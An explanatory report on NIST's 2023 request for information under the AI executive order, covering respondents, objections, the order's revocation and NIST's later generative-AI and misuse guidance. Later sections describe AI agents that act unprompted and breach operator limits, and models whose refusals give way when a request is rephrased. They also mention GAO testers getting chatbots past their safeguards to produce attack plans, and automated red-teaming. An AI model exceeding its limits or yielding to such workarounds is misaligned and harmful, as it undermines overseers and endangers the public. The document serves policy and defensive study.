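# NIST's December 2023 request for information on its tasks under the AI executive order (EO 14110)

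## What did NIST ask the public, and on what authority?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and writes voluntary guidance for industry and government. On 21 December 2023 it published a request for information (RFI), inviting anyone with relevant knowledge to help it prepare for tasks that President Biden had assigned it in Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) of 30 October 2023, on the safe development and use of AI. The tasks concerned the risks of generative AI, the testing of AI systems, AI-generated images and text, and international technical standards. NIST's site lists about 240 submissions. By the time President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, NIST had published several of the documents Biden had requested.

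An RFI is a published notice in which an agency asks the public for facts and views. It proposes no rule and binds nobody. A proposed rule contains the text of requirements that an agency means to impose, and the agency normally has to take comments on that text and respond to the significant ones before it can issue a final rule with the force of law. NIST (2023) labeled its document a notice and told readers that responding was voluntary. The sections of Biden's order behind the RFI call only for guidelines, a report and a plan. Elsewhere in the order, in section 4.2(c), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations making US cloud computing companies report foreign customers who train large AI models (Federal Register, 2023).

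### The framework and the vocabulary

Much of the RFI presupposes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so it does not depend on Biden's later order. Organizations of any size or sector can choose to use it. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a trustworthy AI system does its job reliably and safely, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias under control. People can also find out how such a system works, why it gave a particular result, and who is accountable for it.

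The core of the framework consists of four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and habits for handling AI risk, and it applies at every stage. The other three apply to a particular system at particular points in its life. Mapping means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding what to do about them. A hospital considering a diagnostic program might map who would rely on its output, measure its error rate for different groups of patients, and then manage the risk by restricting the program's use or not buying it.

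The RFI uses several terms as defined in section 3 of EO 14110. Generative AI is the class of models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content, such as text or video. Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and potential for misuse. It is usually done by people who adopt an attacker's methods.

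The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally without human labels, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help designing a weapon.

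Synthetic content means images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified. This can include a photograph heavily retouched with ordinary software. A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, visibly or invisibly. Provenance data record where a piece of content came from and how it changed, and may be stored in a separate data field. A consensus standard is a technical standard that interested parties agree on through a standards body such as ISO or IEEE.

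The word "AI" itself has since become awkward on federal websites. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace it with "superintelligence" or "SI", a change that, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports, some agencies have yet to make. NIST has made it: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI" throughout and gives the name "CAISSI" to the center known until then as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The legal definitions of AI stay as they were for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

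### What Biden's order assigned

The RFI covers assignments in sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the order. The time limits below run from the day Biden signed the order.

| Section of EO 14110 | Task | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
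| 4.1(a)(ii) | Establish guidelines that enable developers, especially of dual-use foundation models, to conduct red-teaming tests | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.5(a) | Report to the White House on standards and techniques for authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content | 240 days | 26 June 2024 |
| 11(b)(i) | Establish a plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |

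*NIST Seeks Public Comment on Developing Standards and Guidelines*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the same dates but also lists finished benchmarks among the items due in July 2024. The order required NIST only to launch an initiative to create benchmarks, and it set no date for completing them. The Secretary of Commerce was formally responsible for the standards plan and the report on synthetic content, with NIST contributing.

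The order required Commerce to develop guidance on authentication and detection tools within 180 days of the synthetic content report, and then to keep it up to date. Within 180 days of the standards plan, Commerce was to report to the President on what it had done under the plan. If Commerce used all the time it had for the plan, the report to the President was due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

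NIST's guidance would not be binding by itself, but other parts of the order could have given it more force. Under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report the results of red-teaming tests based on NIST's guidance to the government. Until that guidance existed, companies were to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. A large AI developer that answered NIST's questions about red-teaming was therefore also commenting on the guidance for tests it would have to report. Section 4.3 began a process for incorporating the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and then making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory.

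### The questions

NIST posed its questions as three lists of topics, one for each group of assignments. It called the lists non-exhaustive, though together they had more than fifty main entries.

**Safety and security.** For the generative AI companion, NIST asked about harms including repression, interference with democratic institutions and gender-based violence. It asked which risks are the responsibility of the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds it into a product, and the end user. It also asked for criteria for defining an error, an incident or a negative impact. Until companies share a definition, nobody can compare their incident records.

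NIST asked for ways to measure whether an AI system worsens chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Test scores alone cannot show this, because a model can do well on a virology exam and still give a would-be attacker little beyond what a textbook offers. The methods NIST listed include comparisons with existing practice and randomized controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with the AI system and others without it. NIST also asked how far evaluation methods generalize over time, across sectors and across uses.

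The list on red-teaming ends with a question about the "appropriate unit of analysis", which could be a model, a system or a deployment. Testers who attack a model alone learn what it can produce without filters or account controls. Testing the whole system covers those safeguards too, but a system that passes may still fail once a customer connects it to email or payments. A developer can test the model and the system before release, but often only the deployer can test the deployment. NIST also asked about the limitations of red-teaming, which practices could fill the gaps, and how companies could share information with outside testers while protecting intellectual property, privacy and security.

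**Synthetic content.** NIST asked about authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content, and about preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also asked how well labels survive manipulation of the content and how easily malicious actors can get around them. Much of the value of labeling depends on the answers. A label that disappears when someone crops an image or takes a screenshot will still identify content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, but it will miss the deceptive content that prompted the concern. NIST asked separately about models with widely available weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and may be able to remove any step that adds a watermark.

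**International standards.** NIST's third list covers terminology, data handling, model training and risk management, as well as the "potential implications of standards for competition and international trade". A shared standard can spare a company from retesting the same product for each country where it sells. It can also favor the companies whose existing methods it is based on, or those that can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings. NIST asked two related questions, about how to make standards work more inclusive and how the government could tell whether its international efforts were having the desired effect.

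NIST asked about cost in all three parts of the request. It asked whether red-teaming and labeling techniques were economically feasible for small as well as large organizations. At the end, it asked about costs and ease of implementation for every topic, and about the benefit to the public if organizations could adopt the tools efficiently.

### Rules and exclusions

Comments were due by 2 February 2024, six weeks after publication, a period that included the winter holidays. Respondents could choose their topics, and most would have had to, because the limit of 25 pages in 12-point type left only about half a page for each entry on NIST's list. NIST preferred specific, actionable information to general statements about challenges and needs, and it asked respondents to identify any AI-generated material.

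NIST refused all confidential submissions and warned that everything it received would become part of the public record. This kept the process open to inspection, but companies with unpublished red-teaming results could not show them to NIST through the RFI without also showing them to competitors and potential attackers. The notice lists the docket for comments on the government's regulations website as NIST-2023-0309, while NIST's *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024* lists it as NIST-2023-0009.

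NIST announced on 19 December 2023 that responses to the RFI would inform draft guidance, which it would then release for another round of public comment. The first deadline was in June, so NIST had fewer than five months after the RFI closed to read the submissions, draft the guidance, consult again and revise.

NIST separately handled several other assignments on cybersecurity, privacy and synthetic nucleic acids. For the nucleic acids, Biden had told NIST to work with industry on screening orders for custom genetic material, so that suppliers could recognize dangerous sequences. NIST also left out of the request its work helping federal agencies apply minimum risk-management practices to their own use of AI.

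### The revocation

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Section 2 revoked 78 presidential actions, including EO 14110. Section 3(b) required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under those actions, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The White House reported the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March.

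Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, EO 14179, which dealt only with AI. Section 5(a) required White House advisers to review all actions taken under EO 14110 and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and consistent with the law. Neither order canceled NIST's publications outright.

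An executive order is a President's instruction to the officials who work under him, and revoking it withdraws the instruction. When EO 14110 was revoked, its unfinished tasks lost their mandate and deadlines, as did the periodic updates Biden had wanted for the guidance on synthetic content. The planned reporting of red-teaming results also lost its basis. Outsiders could not legally compel the government to do any of this work, because the order stated that it created no right enforceable against the government.

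Guidance already published, by contrast, had never imposed a duty, so there was none to lift. A company that had built its procedures around a NIST document could keep using it, and the document stays available until the agency withdraws or rewrites it. NIST also kept its power to write more guidance, because both of Trump's orders leave intact the authority that agencies hold by law. In the RFI, NIST had cited both EO 14110 and a statute, 15 U.S.C. 272, which sets out the agency's functions.

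In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the new administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF, and that revision is in progress. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers the 2023 version for voluntary use and lists the generative AI companion that the agency wrote under Biden's order.

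## Who answered, and what did they make of the exercise?

NIST lists 242 responses to its request. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, and so did groups that warn about the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. About twenty trade associations and business lobbies responded, including ones for software firms, banks, hospitals, telephone companies, record labels and video game publishers. The list also includes privacy and civil rights groups, universities, a nurses' union, Greenpeace USA, New York City's technology office and many small companies that sell tools for testing AI or tracing images.

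About 70 entries give only a person's name and 13 are anonymous, together making up a third of the list. Some of the named people are experts. The entry for Finale Doshi-Velez is a comment that she and Elena Glassman, both computer science professors at Harvard, prepared with the university's Cyberlaw Clinic. They asked NIST to support an open platform where marginalized communities could set their own criteria for judging how well a language model represents their language and culture.

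The figure of 242 only approximates the number of respondents. The company Checkfor.ai has two entries, and twenty states share one. Mozilla is missing from NIST's list, although *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes its comment. That paper took its comments from the Regulations.gov docket, which may not match the list. The American Action Forum, a think tank, is also missing, although its *Federal AI Action* (2024) describes a comment it sent to NIST. NIST may have filed that comment under an author's name.

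Three entries have dates earlier than the notice, including one from January 2023, which is probably a typing error for 2024. Twelve have dates after the deadline. NIST had warned that it might not consider late submissions, but it posted these.

### What people wrote about

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, read the comments to test the conclusions of their survey of red-teaming. They sorted the respondents into six types and looked at which issues the respondents raised and how they argued. Individuals and civil society organizations were the most numerous. Startups and large software companies also sent many comments, while academic groups and government agencies sent the fewest.

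Feffer and colleagues put some respondents in the wrong category. They give New York City's technology office, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business as examples of government agencies, but the last two are private business lobbies. Few government bodies answered, so these two could make up a good part of that category. The scheme also has no category for trade associations. If some of them were counted as civil society, that group looks larger than it was, and business looks smaller. The finding that many individuals wrote is more reliable, because it fits the names on NIST's list.

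Individuals tended to write short comments about data rights and transparency, often angrily. One described generative AI as "unethically trained on art that artists did not give their consent to" and wanted it kept out of the arts and away from the general public. NIST had not asked about consent, and the nearest topics on its lists were best practices for capturing data and training models. It also has no power to decide whether a developer needs an artist's permission. The American Action Forum noted that artists and developers were already fighting over that in court. The most NIST could have done for the artists was recommend that developers record and disclose where their training data came from.

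Small companies often used their comments as sales pitches for their own products. These could still be useful to NIST, which had asked what tools existed and what they cost. But NIST had also asked how easily watermarks could be removed, and companies that sell them have less reason to volunteer that information. Larger companies recommended approaches to regulation and described their internal testing. Companies and civil society groups broadly agreed that NIST should define red-teaming, but they disagreed about how far outsiders should take part in it.

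Feffer and colleagues found most of the organizations' responses cogent, whatever their politics. The exceptions were a couple of right-wing groups, which they thought had purely political reasons for urging NIST not to follow Biden's order. If Feffer and colleagues meant the Republican attorneys general, the description is unfair, because the attorneys general made a legal argument.

### The objections

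On 9 January 2024, twelve business associations asked NIST for at least 60 more days to respond. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they argued that the questions were too complex for the time allowed, and that posting them over the holidays could keep NIST from getting informed answers. According to *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments*, NIST refused and kept the deadline of 2 February. The Chamber complained that business could therefore give only limited feedback, and that this might lead to "potentially inferior rules".

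NIST had a reason to refuse a sixty-day extension. It would have moved the comment deadline to early April, twelve weeks before the report on synthetic content was due, and NIST had promised to publish its drafts for comment between those dates. Axios' *Industry pushes for AI executive order comment delay* (2024) noted that a delay could set back the order's timetable.

Eight of the twelve associations appear on NIST's list despite the short deadline, all with dates on or before 2 February. The deadline may well have made the comments worse, though. About seven in ten of all the entries are dated the day of the deadline, which suggests that many respondents were writing until the last moment. In its one-paragraph answer on synthetic content, the Chamber calls the issue complex and asks for further discussions. It might have written something more useful with another two months, or it might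 have had little to say on the subject.

Twenty Republican state attorneys general sent a letter to Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, objecting mainly to the executive order itself, according to Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like*. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President certain powers over private industry for national defense. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, who led the group, argued that the act lets a President order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology. On this view, Biden needed a new law from Congress before he could make companies test their models and report the results.

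The attorneys general also argued that a government with this much control over developers could press them to suppress some answers in the name of fighting "disinformation". They told NIST not to "push a partisan agenda of censorship", as Fox News reported. They expected the process to discourage AI development and entrench the largest companies, and they called the reporting scheme a "black box" because the government had not disclosed how it would use what companies told it.

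The legal argument applies more to the order's reporting requirement than to NIST's request. NIST doesn't need the Defense Production Act to write voluntary guidance, but companies would have had to report the results of red-teaming tests based on that guidance.

The fear of censorship is harder to assess. The word "disinformation" does not appear in NIST's notice, and its topics include the need for data to reflect freedom of expression. But NIST also asked about interference with democratic institutions, and anyone writing guidance on that has to judge which political content is harmful.

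Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, accepted that NIST should do the work but was concerned about how NIST would get people to agree on methods. Its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) argued that the process must include civil society and the communities that technology has historically affected. The institute also wanted NIST to preserve and expand the "sociotechnical" focus of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), meaning its attention to the people and institutions around an AI system as well as to the software.

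Data & Society also objected on scientific grounds. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), a short summary of the comment, cites a letter to NIST from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Both the committee and the institute regarded existing AI safety tools and methods as contested and lacking in scientific validity. The institute therefore wanted NIST to be precise about which problems a given method or standard can address. If NIST endorsed a test that did not measure what it was supposed to, companies could pass it and still release dangerous products, citing an official document in their defense.

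Consulting the people affected by AI and showing that tests are valid are separate demands. People who have been refused a loan or wrongly arrested because of an algorithm can tell NIST about harms that developers never thought to test for, but their agreement cannot show that a test is valid. That requires experiments. Consultation and experiments both take time, and Biden's order gave NIST very little.

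### The evidence in the comments

NIST had asked for specific information, so how much evidence respondents supplied matters. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied this across federal AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments from 40 dockets, the official files where agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and compared these across types of respondent, adjusting for comment length.

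| Type of respondent | Sources cited, relative to businesses, at equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the common worry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material nobody else can match, at least through public comments alone. They did find that a few organizations rely heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight respondents, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

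NIST's request may be among the 40 dockets, but the appendix gives only the search terms and filters, not a list of the dockets. The request seems to qualify because it concerned AI and led to published guidance, the two conditions for inclusion. But one of the paper's statistical models sorts the same 2,664 comments into 26 dockets, so the number of dockets behind the results is also unclear. The figures are best read as describing federal AI comments in general.

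Tran and colleagues also left out most of the public by excluding comments shorter than two pages. This removed more than 10,000 comments, about 80% of them written by individuals. It would have removed short complaints like those the artists sent to NIST.

Counting citations also undervalues some of the information NIST wanted. OpenAI, for example, told NIST that it repeats its red-teaming of ChatGPT after changing the interface, even if the underlying model is the same, and there may have been no publication to cite for this. Such information can be more useful to NIST than another reference to a research paper, but NIST had to trust that OpenAI's account was accurate.

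### No published reply

NIST posted the comments but appears to have published neither a summary nor a reply. Its web page lists names and dates without commentary. When NIST announced its draft documents in the Federal Register (2024) on 7 May, it told readers where to find the comments. It had no duty to do more, because it was not making a binding rule, and it had not promised to explain what it accepted or why it rejected the rest.

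This makes influence very hard to trace. Even a written reply would not have shown whether a comment had any. In a study cited by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

Without a reply, the main way left to trace a comment's influence is to compare the comments with the documents NIST later published. A match is weak evidence if dozens of respondents asked for the same thing, or if NIST could have found the idea elsewhere. NIST already had the AI RMF and a public working group on generative AI, and in January 2024 it held a workshop that informed its draft on secure software development. An unusual phrase or example that appears in only one comment and then in NIST's text would be stronger evidence. The lack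 of a match is just as hard to interpret, because NIST may have rejected a suggestion, run out of time for it or never noticed it.

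## What did NIST publish on generative AI risk and red-teaming?

Several respondents wanted NIST to define "red-teaming." Google called the term a catch-all, and Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked for aligned definitions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, offered its own definition. Without an agreed definition, a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a product whether it spent an afternoon improvising prompts or had outside specialists attack the product for months, so customers can't tell how thorough the testing was.

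Other requests became more specific after NIST released a first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful models, in July 2024. Several organizations that had answered the RFI wrote again to comment on the draft. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after a model's release. The software trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where nobody could yet give technical guidance on carrying them out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed ordering the objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

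The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepted that the draft dealt only with misuse. But in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it called misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, an equally important concern and asked NIST to cover it too. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was by then making at least its third submission of the year, having already commented on the RFI and on NIST's draft about generative AI, according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* by Schuett, Williams and colleagues.

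### The generative AI profile

NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), its companion to the AI RMF, on 26 July 2024, the last day the order allowed. A profile applies the general framework to a particular technology or setting. This one describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for dealing with them.

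| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, and guesses about people from scattered data |
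| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust in a system, unjustified aversion to it, or emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at large scale, accidental or deliberate |
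| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways of attacking AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models and software that nobody has properly vetted |

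One of the risks is confabulation, in which a model states something false. A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. NIST gives the example of a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A model may also invent citations that seem to support its answer, which makes the error harder to spot.

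One of the matching actions is MS-2.5-003, where "MS" stands for the measure function and "2.5" refers to the part of the AI RMF about showing that a system is valid and reliable. NIST suggests that organizations review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during use. A law firm could look up every case that a research tool cites in a sample of answers, and repeat the check after each update.

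NIST does not suggest a sample size or an acceptable error rate. Under another action, GV-1.3-002, each organization sets its own minimum thresholds for approving a system. A firm could be following the profile whether it tolerates one invented case in a hundred answers or none.

There are 212 actions: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. The draft that NIST released in April 2024 had more than 400 for the same number of risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. Some of the reduction may come from merging actions, because several of the remaining ones combine multiple steps. GV-6.2-003 alone contains six steps for responding to failures in other companies' AI products.

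Even the shorter version is a lot for a small company to work through, and NIST does not rank the actions. It also does not fully answer the question it asked in the RFI about which risks belong to the developer, the deployer and the user. It names the kinds of work relevant to each group of actions, such as AI development or procurement, and leaves organizations to decide which actions apply to them.

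NIST did a little of what it could for the artists who wrote to it about training data. Action GV-1.2-001 recommends policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, while "balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". A developer could keep such records without showing them to any artist. NIST notes only that the legality of training on copyrighted work is under debate in the courts.

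NIST comes closer to Data & Society's concern about the validity of tests when it warns that a model's score on a professional licensing exam, designed for people, does not guarantee that the model is reliable in that profession. Action MS-2.13-001 also recommends that organizations show that each metric captures the concept it is supposed to measure. NIST does not credit Data & Society with either point, and measurement specialists routinely make both. It attributes only one point to "some commenters", whom it doesn't name: that the words "hallucination" and "fabrication" make AI systems sound human.

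NIST defines red-teaming broadly, as a form of "structured public feedback" alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests. The testers may be ordinary users, specialists in a field such as medicine, a mix of both, or people working with an AI system that generates attacks. NIST recommends that testers not be developers of the model under test, and that companies keep a record of the instructions they give testers. These recommendations are useful, but such a broad definition does little to answer Google's complaint.

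### What the profile leaves out

A public working group, which had 2,500 members according to CIO Dive, shaped much of AI 600-1. NIST limited the group to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those subjects, so they cover the twelve risks very unevenly. About a third of the actions are labeled for information integrity, many of them because they concern tracing where content came from, while only four are labeled for environmental impacts.

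NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed, excluding "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. This kept guesswork out of guidance intended for ordinary businesses, but the profile would also become outdated quickly, because evidence about a new capability usually appears only after someone has built it.

NIST's 2024 passage on biological weapons is now dated. NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. It limited the finding to the models of that time and warned that specialized biological design tools might offer more help.

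By 2025 leading developers were no longer relying on that finding. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out the risk, so their decisions don't show how much help a real attacker would get. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* called the misuse of AI for these weapons and for cyberattacks an urgent concern for governments and companies.

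The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has more direct evidence on conventional attacks. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO staff tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. Two of the chatbots produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb, and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO staff got around them with common techniques and obtained each plan in less than twelve hours.

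GAO checked that the plans were workable, which does not show whether the chatbots gave more than a determined person could find elsewhere. Researchers call that difference uplift. The studies NIST cited in 2024 were attempts to measure it, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating it.

### Guidance on deliberate misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to continue the work the order began, wrote AI 800-1, NIST's main response to the order's task on red-teaming. Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), contains seven objectives and twenty practices. These are mainly for the company that first develops a model, since it knows most about how the model works and controls its initial release.

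Suppose such a company plans a model that will be much better at programming than its last one. Under the first objective, it studies similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. Before training starts, it writes threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. A criminal gang and a foreign government may need separate profiles, even if both want the model to find flaws in software. The company then estimates how likely and serious each harm is, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that of tools attackers already have.

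The second objective is to plan safeguards, and the third is to protect the model from theft. If safety depends on keeping the model's weights secret, NIST recommends developing the model only when the risk of theft is low enough, and changing or halting the work if the risk grows. The company then measures what the model can do, decides whether and how to release it, monitors it for misuse, and publishes an account of how it managed the risks. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety in the release decision, because attackers keep learning after testing ends.

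Red-teaming has a much narrower purpose here than in AI 600-1. Under Practice 4.2, the red team acts as a malicious user and tries to get past the safeguards. Several of NIST's recommendations are meant to prevent false reassurance. When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the team should get a substitute that is at least as easy, because testers might otherwise fail at the substitute while an attacker could succeed at the real task. The testers should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If they have less time or expertise than an attacker, the company can compensate by giving them deeper access or dividing the task into parts.

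NIST asked in the RFI whether tests should target a model, a system or a deployment. AI 800-1 suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. Testing at all three levels is sensible, though expensive, and comparing the results can show which layer of protection is effective.

NIST acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if the user rephrases it. It also warns that results from controlled tests may not hold in the real world, and that companies may lack the expertise to judge whether a model could help make a weapon. Even so, NIST sets no common level of risk above which a company should withhold a model, and leaves each developer to apply its own tolerance. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists risk thresholds first among five proposed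 changes.

NIST prepared the second draft after more than 70 experts commented on the first. It added an appendix on methods for evaluating models, and other appendices apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. The draft also describes what cloud companies, app stores, outside auditors and others can do, so it addresses the RFI's question about responsibility more directly than AI 600-1 does.

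Parts of the second draft resemble what commenters had requested. NIST recommends that developers send verified reports of misuse to incident databases, although it did not create the reporting mechanism that the Center for Data Innovation wanted. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that current science may not allow companies to achieve every objective in full, which is close to SIIA's point, though the footnote does not call the objectives "aspirational". A diagram places the objectives along the AI lifecycle, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy might have liked, but the number of objectives is still seven. NIST received so many comments on the text that no single organization can claim much credit for these similarities.

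The draft did not cover accidental harm, including misalignment. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted that the draft also did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, but considered the limited scope understandable and was glad that NIST had stated it clearly.

### An unfinished draft and a renamed institute

The institute released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked EO 14110. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute's page for such documents, lists only that draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025, although some sources describe AI 800-1 as final. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) covered the later documents AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but did not mention AI 800-1. NIST therefore appears never to have finished its main guidance on red-teaming, which the order had required by July 2024.

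In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The center's priorities also changed. In the March 2026 slides they include spreading the use of American AI, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the center's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

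Much of the testing continued under the new names. According to the slides, CAISI evaluates models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and leads a task force of federal agencies on these risks. Leading developers have agreed to give it access to models before and after release, and they waive their terms of service so that it can try to break the safeguards. CAISI has also built an automated red-teaming system that generates attacks, keeps the more successful ones and improves on them. It says it built the system because standard security tests often overstate a model's robustness against an attacker who adapts.

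NIST has also produced tools and guidance for people who run their own tests. It released Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI models, alongside the first draft of AI 800-1, and recommends it in AI 600-1. AI 800-2, which was a draft in March 2026, covers automated evaluations and how to make their results valid and reproducible. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform that grades models in selected areas using data unavailable elsewhere, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

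The October 2026 guidance on incidents comes close to the subject the Center for AI Policy had asked NIST to cover. In 2024, NIST had left speculative risks from more advanced systems out of AI 600-1, but the new guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions without being told to and breach the limits their operators set. NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, recommend ten voluntary practices for companies, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting that activity down, and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work.

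### The revision ordered in 2025

The AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST had not published a revised framework by March 2026, when its slides listed the revision as future work. In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and NIST does not appear to have published one since.

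The instruction covers the AI RMF and does not mention AI 600-1, but three of the twelve risks in AI 600-1 concern the same subjects. "Information integrity" covers misinformation and disinformation. "Harmful bias or homogenization" covers discrimination and the underrepresentation of women and minorities in generated images. The description of "environmental impacts" includes an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States. More than half of the profile's 212 actions are labeled with at least one of these three risks.

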